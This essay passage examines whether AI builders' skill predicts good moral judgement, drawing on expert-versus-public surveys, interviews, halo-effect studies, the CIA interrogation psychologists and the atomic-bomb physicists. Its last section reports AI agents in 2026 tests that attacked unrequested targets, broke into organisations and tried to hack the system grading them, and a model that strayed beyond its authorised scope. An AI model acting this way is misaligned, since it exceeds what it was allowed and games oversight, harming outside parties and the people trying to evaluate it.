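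AI experts can disagree with the public without making a moral error. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that 62 per cent of AI experts expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of American adults. The experts may have known more about self-driving vehicles, and the figures give no reason to think they cared less about drivers. The majority can also be wrong on moral questions. But a large gap matters because AI builders make choices for people who never appointed them.

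### AI experts and the American public

McClain and her colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 of them who lived in the United States answered their survey. Pew also surveyed 5,410 adults from its regular panel.

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
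| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned that AI will weaken connections between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

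The experts were far more hopeful, but they were about as worried as everyone else about bias, false information and weak regulation. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about what AI will do rather than what people want from it.

Different predictions may not fully explain why the experts were less concerned than the public about job losses. Only 39 per cent of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64 per cent of the public. If everyone who was highly concerned about job losses also expected them, then about 64 per cent of the experts who expected losses were highly concerned (25 out of 39), compared with about 88 per cent of the members of the public who did (56 out of 64). The experts may have cared less, expected smaller losses, or thought that people would find other work.

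Self-interest could also influence the experts' views, since three quarters of them expected to benefit personally. Pew found that 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts at private companies. Company staff may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see, or they may judge their own side generously, as the negotiators did in the experiments on self-serving bias. People who distrust companies may also be less willing to work for them.

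The overall result depends on the proportion of men and women among the experts. A positive effect on the country was expected by 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women. Roughly three quarters of the experts must have been men, since the overall figure was 56 per cent. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 per cent, still far above the public's 17 per cent. Female experts were three times as likely to be optimistic as American women in general (12 per cent).

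Pew could adjust the public's answers to match the make-up of the population, but nobody has a reliable census of AI experts. The experts' figures therefore describe only those who responded. The public survey has the same problem, though less severely. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, 91 per cent of the panel members it approached took part, but the rate falls to 3 per cent when it includes people who had declined to join the panel or had left it. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some of the experts probably study AI without building it.

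### Using other people's work

Companies train AI models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether companies should be allowed to do this without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Their final sample contained 76 practitioners, mostly academics, and 212 members of the public. Of the practitioners, 31 per cent were in favour and 64 per cent against, compared with 4 per cent and 90 per cent of the public.

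Practitioners gain from easy access to data, and Loakman and Lin point out that this creates a possible conflict of interest. But members of the public have interests too, especially if they fear that a model trained on their work will replace them. Practitioners may also know better how hard it would be to contact millions of copyright holders. The gap is a good reason not to let practitioners settle the question alone, but it doesn't show which side is right.

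Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people exchange survey answers, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Most respondents were European, and 30 per cent of the public respondents, the largest group, worked in technology outside AI. Although 31 per cent of 76 is only about 24 people, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 percentage points. But practitioners who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't.

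A comparison with Pew's survey shows how much results can depend on the sample and the wording. Only 15 per cent of Pew's experts were more concerned than excited about AI. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 46 per cent of practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 51 per cent expected its future effect to be negative. The public was more pessimistic in both surveys. It would be unwise to quote either survey's figures as the opinion of "AI researchers".

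If half of these practitioners really think AI harms society, they may have different reasons for working on it anyway. Loakman and Lin suggest that some stay to steer it in a better direction. A researcher who screens scans for cancer could also believe that AI does harm overall but that her own work does good. Others may stay for the salary, or because they have spent ten years training only for this work. These explanations imply very different degrees of moral motivation, and we can't tell from the survey which ones apply.

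In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues surveyed 175 AI practitioners and a representative sample of 743 Americans about values such as fairness, privacy and safety. On average, the practitioners considered these values less important than the public did and emphasised different ones.

Later work agrees only in part. The answers about copyright and the experts' lower concern about jobs and human connection fit the earlier result, but Pew found no difference in concern about bias. The two surveys don't directly contradict each other, because importance and concern are different. An engineer may think fairness matters enormously but feel little concern because she believes her team has dealt with it.

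### Who knows the arguments about risk

Good intentions are not enough if researchers don't know how their work might go wrong, and experts disagree enormously about the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects their guesses at p(doom), the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun puts it at 0 per cent, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50, and Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100.

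*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any final goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried.

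Researchers' level of concern may explain how much they know about the dangers of AI, rather than the reverse. People who already worry are more likely to read about the dangers, and sceptics may have decided that the subject isn't worth studying. Some researchers may also have thought about the problem without knowing its name.

Still, researchers can't have rejected an argument for good reasons if they have never heard it. Field describes many of the experts as highly skilled in machine learning but with little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, so the survey counts against the idea that people skilled enough to build AI will also have thought carefully about whether and how to build it. Many also seem to agree that researchers should be concerned about AI safety without having looked into it themselves, much as ethics professors endorsed giving to charity more readily than they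 gave.

Knowing the arguments doesn't produce agreement either. LeCun and Hinton have argued about these risks in public for years and still disagree. Field found that experts fall into two broad camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people can't. Two researchers may be equally unwilling to endanger anyone and still disagree about whether a project is safe, so a researcher's p(doom) isn't evidence of good or bad values.

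Many AI researchers already supported safety work by 2021. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. About two thirds thought the field should give safety research a higher priority, and a large majority opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Field's respondents seem to share this concern about safety, as do Pew's experts, who mostly feared too little regulation.

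But only about 17 per cent of the researchers whom Zhang and her colleagues contacted took part, so a view held by most respondents could be a minority view among everyone contacted. For example, if two thirds of respondents wanted more safety research but only 40 per cent of the rest did, the figure for the whole group would be about 45 per cent. Nobody knows whether the people who ignored the survey were less interested in ethics or just busier.

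### How AI professionals talk about moral questions

For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 44 people who worked with AI. They conducted 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and 13 people took part in both years. To recruit participants, Anthis looked through the attendance lists of online AI events on LinkedIn and invited attendees whose profiles mentioned AI.

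Few of the interviewees were building the most advanced models. Managers made up 20 per cent of the group, data scientists 18 per cent, researchers 16 per cent and software engineers 14 per cent. The group also included consultants, a lawyer, a diplomat and a man who sold customer-service chatbots. At least one worked as a researcher at a leading AI laboratory. Half lived in the United States, and about three quarters were men. Anthis and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative group and did not count how many people held each view. The interviews therefore show what kinds of moral reasoning occur among AI professionals, but not how common each kind is at companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

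Participants mostly agreed that AI was already affecting society, but they found it hard to say who was responsible for the harm. Most often they blamed the data. One participant, Paul, said that an AI can't itself be biased but can produce biased results from bad data. Simon, the chatbot salesman, said that people keep adding pieces to systems that others have built, so no one understands or takes responsibility for the whole system. Manish objected that developers can't just ignore the problem and blame what went into the system.

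Manish has the better argument. Someone chose the data, decided the results were good enough and put the system to use. Simon may be right that no single person understands all of it, but several people can share responsibility, and each of them still has some. If a bridge collapses, the engineers can't excuse themselves by pointing out that one team designed the supports and another the deck.

Paul had also sat on an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation. He said it broke up without agreeing on any standard, partly because members were frustrated that they couldn't treat the AI as a moral agent. He thought they could at least have agreed on a few basic rules for the people who built and used AI, without deciding whether the machine itself could be guilty of anything.

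The interviewers also asked about conflicts between goals that participants valued, such as accuracy and fairness, or personalised services and privacy. Some participants denied that such conflicts existed. Davood thought companies couldn't make money from an unethical AI because nobody would use it. That may be true of a medical system that gives dangerous advice, but people might pay for the flattering chatbot described earlier. His view is also convenient for someone who sells AI, since it means he never has to choose between making money and acting ethically.

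Others recognised the conflicts but thought that someone else should settle them. Marco, who held a senior position in AI policy, said his role was to explain the options to those who would decide, and that he would not hold either choice against them. Anthis and colleagues found that participants consistently assigned such decisions to other people and institutions. This is sometimes reasonable. An engineer has no special right to decide how much privacy the public should give up, and it might be arrogant of her to try. But nobody makes the decision if engineers leave it to managers, managers leave it to customers, and customers assume that the engineers have dealt with it.

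Erik was an exception. When a government offered his company a project to automate decisions about university scholarships, he argued against it and blocked it, apparently at some personal sacrifice. We have only his account, but it is one of the few places in the interviews where someone describes acting on a moral judgement instead of just expressing one.

Many participants avoided moral questions. Richard said, "I think I already have my ethics covered", and Sergio said that he stopped listening whenever he heard words like "catastrophic". Those who did discuss morality usually talked about either the benefits of AI or its risks, but not both. Deepak, for example, compared the power of today's AI companies with the power Britain had when it destroyed the Indian textile industry, and feared that these companies could manipulate people as well as economies.

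These attitudes would probably turn up in any profession, so they are weak evidence that AI professionals are worse than other people. Accountants asked about the ethics of tax avoidance might say much the same. But if working with AI reliably made people thoughtful about its moral problems, we would expect fewer of them to consider those problems settled or someone else's responsibility.

### Why people expect the clever to be good

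The halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities seem better too, may be one reason people find the idea of a link between understanding minds and moral wisdom attractive even though the evidence for it is modest. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, after he noticed that army officers' ratings of men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were suspiciously similar for each man.

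In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who had a foreign accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing. They mostly denied that liking him had affected these ratings.

Moral character can affect judgements of ability in the same way. Stellar and Willer (2018) found that people considered someone who had behaved immorally less competent, even though they said moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. The selection argument depends on the opposite inference, from ability to character. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people make this inference. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and fixed their plans in advance. The five main studies all compared an imaginary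 AI called OmegaAI with an imaginary man called Tom.

In one study, 695 British participants read that experts had rated a man named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI either extremely high or very low on one quality, such as intelligence or morality. Participants who read that intelligence was high expected the man or AI to be more moral than did those who read that it was low. Participants also inferred intelligence from morality, and they thought an immoral man particularly unintelligent.

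Calling a clever person "moral" could mean only that they understand moral rules better, which would be quite reasonable. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. That definition is nearly the same as Bostrom's definition of intelligence and Aristotle's idea of cleverness.

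In one study, 362 people read about either a man named Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, each of which began with very low intelligence. Tom then took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent, while OmegaAI improved through a breakthrough in machine learning. Participants rated the character before and after the change on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average changes in these ratings, calculated from the study's statistical model.

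| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Tom's gain in trustworthiness was small enough to be due to chance, and the evidence that OmegaAI seemed less dangerous was weak. The evidence for the other changes was stronger. Participants knew only that the man or machine had become better at reaching its goals, but they concluded that it would also care more about other people. In the last study, 365 people said directly that they expected greater intelligence to increase moral motivation, about equally for Tom and the AI.

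The halo effect can't be the whole explanation, because it should make every good quality seem better to a similar degree, but participants expected intelligence to improve moral competence more than moral motivation. In the last study, they also expected it to make both Tom and the AI more trustworthy and more dangerous. These beliefs are fairly sensible together, since a clever agent can do more harm if it wants to.

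Another possible reason, Myers and Everett suggest, is that people assume an AI has ethical developers who will make sure it behaves well. The participants' trust in the AI would then partly be trust in its developers. But this doesn't explain why they expected the same of Tom, who had only taken a pill.

### From Tom to the engineers

Myers and Everett were mainly interested in machines and never asked participants about engineers. But Tom was human, and participants still inferred good motives from his intelligence, so it is plausible that people judge engineers similarly. An impressive AI model might therefore make its builders seem kinder and more honest as well as cleverer.

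The effect may be weaker for AI researchers. Tom went from very low to superhuman intelligence, while an AI researcher's intelligence differs much less from that of the people judging her. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Tom, so they may have relied on his intelligence more than they would have if they had known his employer, his income and how he had treated his colleagues. People know some of these things about the leaders of AI companies, and may also have opinions about the technology industry that outweigh any admiration for their intelligence.

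How people learn about someone's intelligence may also affect how much they trust him. Participants who rated Tom before and after his sudden gain in intelligence didn't trust him significantly more afterwards, and they thought him more dangerous. In the last study, which asked directly what the gain would change, participants expected him to become only slightly more trustworthy. But in the studies that described him as either intelligent or unintelligent, with no sudden change, people trusted the intelligent Tom more. Engineers are closer to this second case, since most were intelligent long before they became publicly known. Koverola and colleagues (2022) had found that people who used technology to raise their abilities to superhuman levels seemed less moral to others, perhaps because the enhancement seemed unnatural.

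Researchers could easily test this directly. They could describe two AI engineers with the same record of conduct, one much more skilled than the other, and ask which one people would trust to decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release. They should ask separately about each engineer's technical judgement and her willingness to put safety before her own interests. People can reasonably trust a more skilled engineer more to find a fault, but her skill is a poor reason to expect her to report it when that would cost her a bonus.

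Until someone runs such a test, the popularity of the belief that clever builders will be good is weak evidence that it's true. People who credit a man with better motives because of a pill would probably believe something similar about engineers whether or not it was true. The belief may still be partly right, since ability and conduct may have a slight positive correlation.

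## Historical cases of psychologists and physicists

Historical cases show what experts did when a government wanted their help and lives were at stake. Survey respondents risk nothing by their answers, and students in a money game risk only a few dollars. A single case shows that a behavior is possible but not how common it is. If the case is well documented, it may also show what led to the behavior.

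The cases below concern psychologists who helped the United States government with interrogations after 2001, and physicists who built the atomic bomb. Official reports and surviving documents record in unusual detail what these people knew and how they argued. But investigators seldom examine good conduct as they do scandals, so the best-documented cases are probably worse than typical ones. To partly correct for this, both accounts include people with the same training who objected.

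### The CIA's interrogation programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. Interrogators slammed prisoners against walls, kept them awake, forced them into painful positions and poured water over their faces until they felt they were drowning. The fullest public account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, concluded that the treatment was torture under any common meaning of the word.

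According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, two contract psychologists devised the CIA's interrogation techniques. The Lincoln Daily News reported that intelligence sources had identified them as James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen. Both had worked at an Air Force school that prepares American personnel for mistreatment in captivity. Neither had experience as an interrogator or specialised knowledge of al-Qaeda.

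Mitchell and Jessen based their approach on "learned helplessness", a state in which an animal or person who has repeatedly suffered something they couldn't escape stops trying to, even when they can. Martin Seligman and other psychologists discovered it in the 1960s by giving electric shocks to dogs, and the research later helped to explain depression. Therapists used the idea to help people recover from this state, but Mitchell and Jessen wanted to induce it in prisoners so that they would stop resisting questions.

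This looks like the amplification of motives described earlier, but it isn't clear that the two men understood the relevant part of the mind very well. They knew one piece of psychology and applied it to a job that required several others. The theory predicts that a helpless prisoner will give up, but not that he will tell the truth, and the CIA had concluded from its own experience that coercion would probably produce false answers.

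They also had strong reasons not to notice this. The committee found that they helped assess whether the programme worked and judged whether prisoners, including those they were interrogating themselves, were psychologically fit for more interrogation. The company they founded in 2005 received $81 million before the CIA ended its contract in 2009. A contractor who reports that his own method has failed may lose the work. Feinstein also recalls how frightened Americans were in late 2001, when another attack seemed likely, though she calls this a warning for the future and not an excuse.

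The psychologists' expertise also had a legal use. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues explain in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (2015) that Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA in 2002 that causing mental pain was torture only if the interrogator intended it to be severe. An interrogator could consult experts to show that he had no such intention. A psychologist's assurance could therefore give everyone else in the room a legal defense against a charge of torture.

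Mitchell defended his work at a hearing at Guantánamo Bay in 2020, testifying that he believed his moral obligation to protect American lives had outweighed the discomfort of terrorists. If he was sincere, he didn't lack moral motivation, and any fault was in his judgement. That judgement depended on the factual assumptions that the techniques would save lives and that the prisoners were terrorists. The committee found that the CIA had wrongfully held at least 26 of the 119 prisoners.

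The CIA disputes much of this. In a passage reproduced in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Perspectives on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques*, it admits some inaccurate statements about the programme but rejects the committee's conclusion that the programme produced no useful intelligence. It also replied that Mitchell and Jessen had the most relevant expertise available. The committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records but did not themselves interview CIA officials. These objections bear much more on whether the techniques worked than on who designed them.

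Other psychologists in the programme recommended less isolated conditions for prisoners, and medical staff questioned whether the techniques were safe or effective. Managers regularly overrode them, and supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing. So people with similar training reached different conclusions, and the CIA chose whose advice to follow.

The CIA chose which psychologists to hire, which limits what the case can show about psychologists in general. The American Psychological Association (APA), the profession's main body in the United States, had more than 120,000 members. If 99.9 per cent of them would have refused such work, 120 would still have accepted, and the CIA needed only two. A profession can have high average standards and still offer very little protection against a client who can look for the exceptions.

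### The American Psychological Association's ethics rules

The leaders of the American Psychological Association (APA) are harder to dismiss as exceptions, because their profession had put them in charge. In 2005 the APA set up a task force to decide how far psychologists could ethically take part in interrogations. The task force met for three days in June and produced twelve guidelines, which the board adopted within a week as an emergency measure.

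Nine years later the association hired David Hoffman, a lawyer, to investigate accusations that it had colluded with the government. He and his team read more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. They concluded that the APA's ethics director had worked secretly with psychologists at the Defense Department to keep the guidelines no stricter than the department wanted. The guidelines banned involvement in torture, but APA officials knew that the government defined torture very narrowly. An early draft also included a ban, with a large loophole, on psychologists helping to cause distress deliberately. A task force member from the Defense Department replaced that passage by hand with wording without the ban.

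The Department of Defense was one of the largest employers of psychologists, and it was then deciding whether psychologists or psychiatrists would lead its support for interrogations. One senior American Psychological Association (APA) official in the discussions was married to a military psychologist who worked on interrogations at Guantánamo, and nobody disclosed this. In 2006 the department gave psychologists priority. An assistant secretary of defense said that the APA's clear support had influenced the department's thinking, and that the American Psychiatric Association had been less supportive. Psychiatrists also understand minds professionally, but their association opposed direct participation in interrogations.

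Hoffman and colleagues found many emails about publicity and about pleasing the Defense Department, but little discussion of what would be right. This surprised them, because an ethics director led the process. They describe him as brilliant, highly educated and charming. They found no evidence that APA officials knew about the secret interrogation programme, but concluded that the officials had good reason to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out more. Avoiding evidence takes even less effort than motivated reasoning, because there is nothing unwelcome to explain away.

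Several of the people Hoffman criticised say he got it badly wrong, and the Society for Military Psychology's *The Hoffman Report* collects their replies. Morgan Banks, Debra Dunivin, Larry James and Russ Newman called his work a "rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief" that guessed at people's motives. They complained above all that he left out restrictive Defense Department rules that already governed military interrogations in 2005. If they are right, guidelines that matched those rules were much less permissive than they look. That would answer the charge that the APA opened the way to abuse, but it wouldn't explain why its officials wrote so little about the ethics.

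Three retired military psychologists also sued for defamation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023). A trial judge dismissed the case under a local law that allows early dismissal of suits that target public debate. The full D.C. Court of Appeals upheld that law in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025) but did not settle whether Hoffman's account is accurate. The appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to a Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) brief.

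Some of the APA's strongest critics were psychologists. Task force members from outside the Defense Department had asked for definitions based on the Geneva Conventions, and one resigned in January 2006. Other critics campaigned for years. The profession corrected itself only after ten years and an outside investigation, when the association's council voted 157 to 1 in August 2015 to prohibit psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations.

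### Misconduct by researchers who studied morality

Studying morality doesn't guarantee honesty either. Marc Hauser, a Harvard psychologist, helped compare the moral judgements of psychopaths with those of other people. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had fabricated or falsified data or methods in other research, on monkeys. He neither admitted nor denied it. The same year, three Dutch university committees reported fraud in 55 publications by Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist whose topics included what makes people discriminate against others. In both cases, junior researchers in the same field had reported their suspicions. Two notorious cases among many thousands of researchers don't show how common misconduct is.

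### Physicists and the atomic bomb

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had no special knowledge of minds, but their case is relevant to the selection argument because their project was extremely difficult.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project with the British team. Miller (2005), in *Leaving Manhatten Project*, quotes Rotblat's account of how he convinced himself to do the research. He reasoned that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, and he never imagined that the Allies would use theirs.

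In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. By the end of that year it was clear Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of spying. He showed that it was false, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

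Those who stayed most often told Rotblat that they were curious. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to discuss the bomb's use. Others hoped it would save American lives or worried about their careers, and he thought the majority were content to let someone else decide. Rotblat was writing forty years later about people he disagreed with. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where Rotblat worked, gave a similar explanation at a government hearing in 1954. He said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded, as had happened with the atomic bomb.

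In June 1945, with Germany defeated and the bomb almost ready, two groups of scientists gave opposite advice about using it on Japan. At the University of Chicago, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, opposed an attack without warning. They argued as follows:

1. Scientists in other countries know the basic physics, so the United States can keep its monopoly for only a few years.
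2. American cities will then be exposed to sudden destruction, and only an international agreement can protect them.
3. Other nations won't trust a country that developed such a weapon in secret and used it without warning.
4. So the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other nations.

The Franck Report also said that if an agreement was unlikely, it would be better not to reveal the bomb yet, because revealing it would start the arms race sooner. Most of its case rested on American security, and relatively little on the people of Japan.

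Five days later a panel of four physicists gave the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi (1945) wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", although they wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon first. They also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems it raised.

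The disclaimer was honest, but the panel had just given advice on that kind of problem. Franck and his colleagues also denied having any authority on policy, but they concluded that they had a duty to speak because they knew of a danger the public could not know about. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, took the opposite view in a letter that July. He argued that happening to develop the bomb gave scientists no right to a say in its use. Modesty about their expertise can therefore lead scientists to object or give them an excuse to keep quiet.

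The two documents may have had little effect. The government committee that the panel advised had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and it confirmed this on 21 June. When Franck took his report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War was away, according to the Nuclear Museum. It is uncertain whether the secretary ever read the report.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, had helped to start the American project in 1939 by getting Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about a German bomb. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking the president not to use the weapon unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender in detail and had refused them. Seventy scientists signed. The Chicago laboratory also polled 150 of its scientists that month:

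| Preferred course | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it in the war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in the war | 2% |

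Few of the scientists chose immediate full use, but the poll left unclear whether a "military demonstration" could mean destroying a city. In an August Gallup poll, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings. The scientists may have been more cautious because they understood the weapon better. But the public was answering a different question, after the bombings and as the war was ending. Nobody held a similar poll of the scientists at Los Alamos.

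### Why the physicists disagreed

Both groups understood the physics, so it can't explain why they disagreed, but they did make different predictions about people. Arthur Compton, who sat on the panel and oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note to Franck's report objecting that the report ignored the lives using the bomb would save. He also thought the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would be like unless the bomb was used. Franck's group doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight.

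The panel had closer contact with the government, but this doesn't seem to have given it much better information. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that its members "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan. Japan announced its surrender six days after the second bomb, but the Soviet Union had also just entered the war against it, and historians still argue about which mattered more. Franck's group was right about the arms race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

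Position probably mattered more. By 1945 the Chicago scientists had finished most of their work, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) observes that they had more time and distance for second thoughts. At Los Alamos people were rushing to prepare the first test. The panel's members also had an official role, and someone a government asks how to use a weapon may find it hard to answer that it shouldn't be used. But position can't be the whole explanation, because Rotblat left Los Alamos while everyone around him stayed.

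The physicists also differed in their loyalties. The panel wrote of an obligation to the nation to help save American lives, whereas Groves's remark had shocked Rotblat, who saw it as a betrayal of the Russians. Franck and Szilard were refugees from Nazi Germany, and Germany's defeat removed their main reason for wanting a bomb. But Fermi, who had fled fascist Italy, joined in recommending its use.

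Franck's case is the best evidence for character. In 1933 he gave up his professorship at Göttingen in protest at the Nazis' dismissal of Jewish academics, although as a war veteran he could have kept it. When he joined the bomb project, he made Compton promise to let him put his views to senior officials before the United States used the bomb, if no other country had one by then. He secured this right to object before he was caught up in the work, which resembles the procedures that reduced bias in the experiments on negotiators.

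But either character can change or it doesn't always lead to the same choice. Franck had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War. Fermi recommended using the atomic bomb in 1945, but four years later he signed a statement that called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light". By then the United States was at peace, and the new weapon was far more destructive and didn't exist yet. Fermi knew about as much physics on both occasions. Circumstances seem to explain much of what most of these physicists did, while character may explain why a few, like Rotblat, acted against the pressure they were under.

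### How far the comparison with AI builders goes

Like the physicists, AI builders know about possible dangers before most other people do and find the work fascinating. Many also believe that if they don't build the technology, someone less careful will. Rotblat left when the physicists' rival dropped out, though almost none of his colleagues did, and his story suggests a test for this belief. An engineer who gives it as her reason for staying could write down now what would make it false, such as a rival dropping out, and see whether she leaves if that happens.

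The psychologists' case is closer to AI development in other respects. The APA's leaders valued a powerful client, and Mitchell and Jessen helped judge whether their own product worked. An AI company that tests the safety of a model it wants to sell is in a similar position. But Mitchell and Jessen were trained psychologists, and most AI engineers are not.

The physicists worked under military secrecy during a world war, and the president decided how to use what they built. They could tell themselves, with some justification, that the decision belonged to an elected government. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to build and release. AI researchers can resign without anyone suspecting them of spying, and can usually find another well-paid job, so it is easier for them to object. But they may also become rich by staying, which the physicists could not expect.

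The physicists knew what a bomb was for, whereas an AI model has many uses, most of them harmless, and its builders can't fully predict what it will do. Franck and Szilard also had a single, dramatic decision to oppose, which was whether to use the bomb on Japan. An AI company may release a slightly more capable model every few months, and its engineers may never feel that they face such a decision.

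## How AI companies and their leaders have acted

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a swarm of AI agents, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he thought a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Every company building such systems had to decide whether to carry on at the same speed, a more dramatic decision than they usually face.

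The companies' decisions are the most direct evidence of AI builders' judgement, because they involve real people and real stakes. But they are hard to interpret, since a leader who pauses a model may care about safety, fear a lawsuit, want to reassure investors, or not yet understand what went wrong.

### The pauses of 2026

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and monitor them more closely. It delayed larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. "Critical" means roughly that a model could break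 into well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Anthropic at first saw no need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company still insisted its safety measures were solid enough. By the end of the month it had paused some of its riskier training, and in November it delayed its next model.

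| What the company held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training, including some for Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its own models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date reported | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
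| Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

Reuters reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic reported its August pause in a post on its alignment and security efforts.

OpenAI's first pause is some evidence of good judgement, since the company gave up time while its main rival said it would carry on. But a company that cared only about money might also have paused, because an agent that breaks into other companies exposes its maker to lawsuits and frightens customers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The length of the pause doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying it couldn't rule out critical abilities. Its engineers may have fixed what they set out to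 fix by then, or they may have stopped looking when the delay became expensive.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and gave up a product the public was expecting. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, since few businesses would want to buy a model that goes beyond its instructions.

Anthropic's November delay has fewer competing explanations. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the company wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional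 employees to safety projects and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

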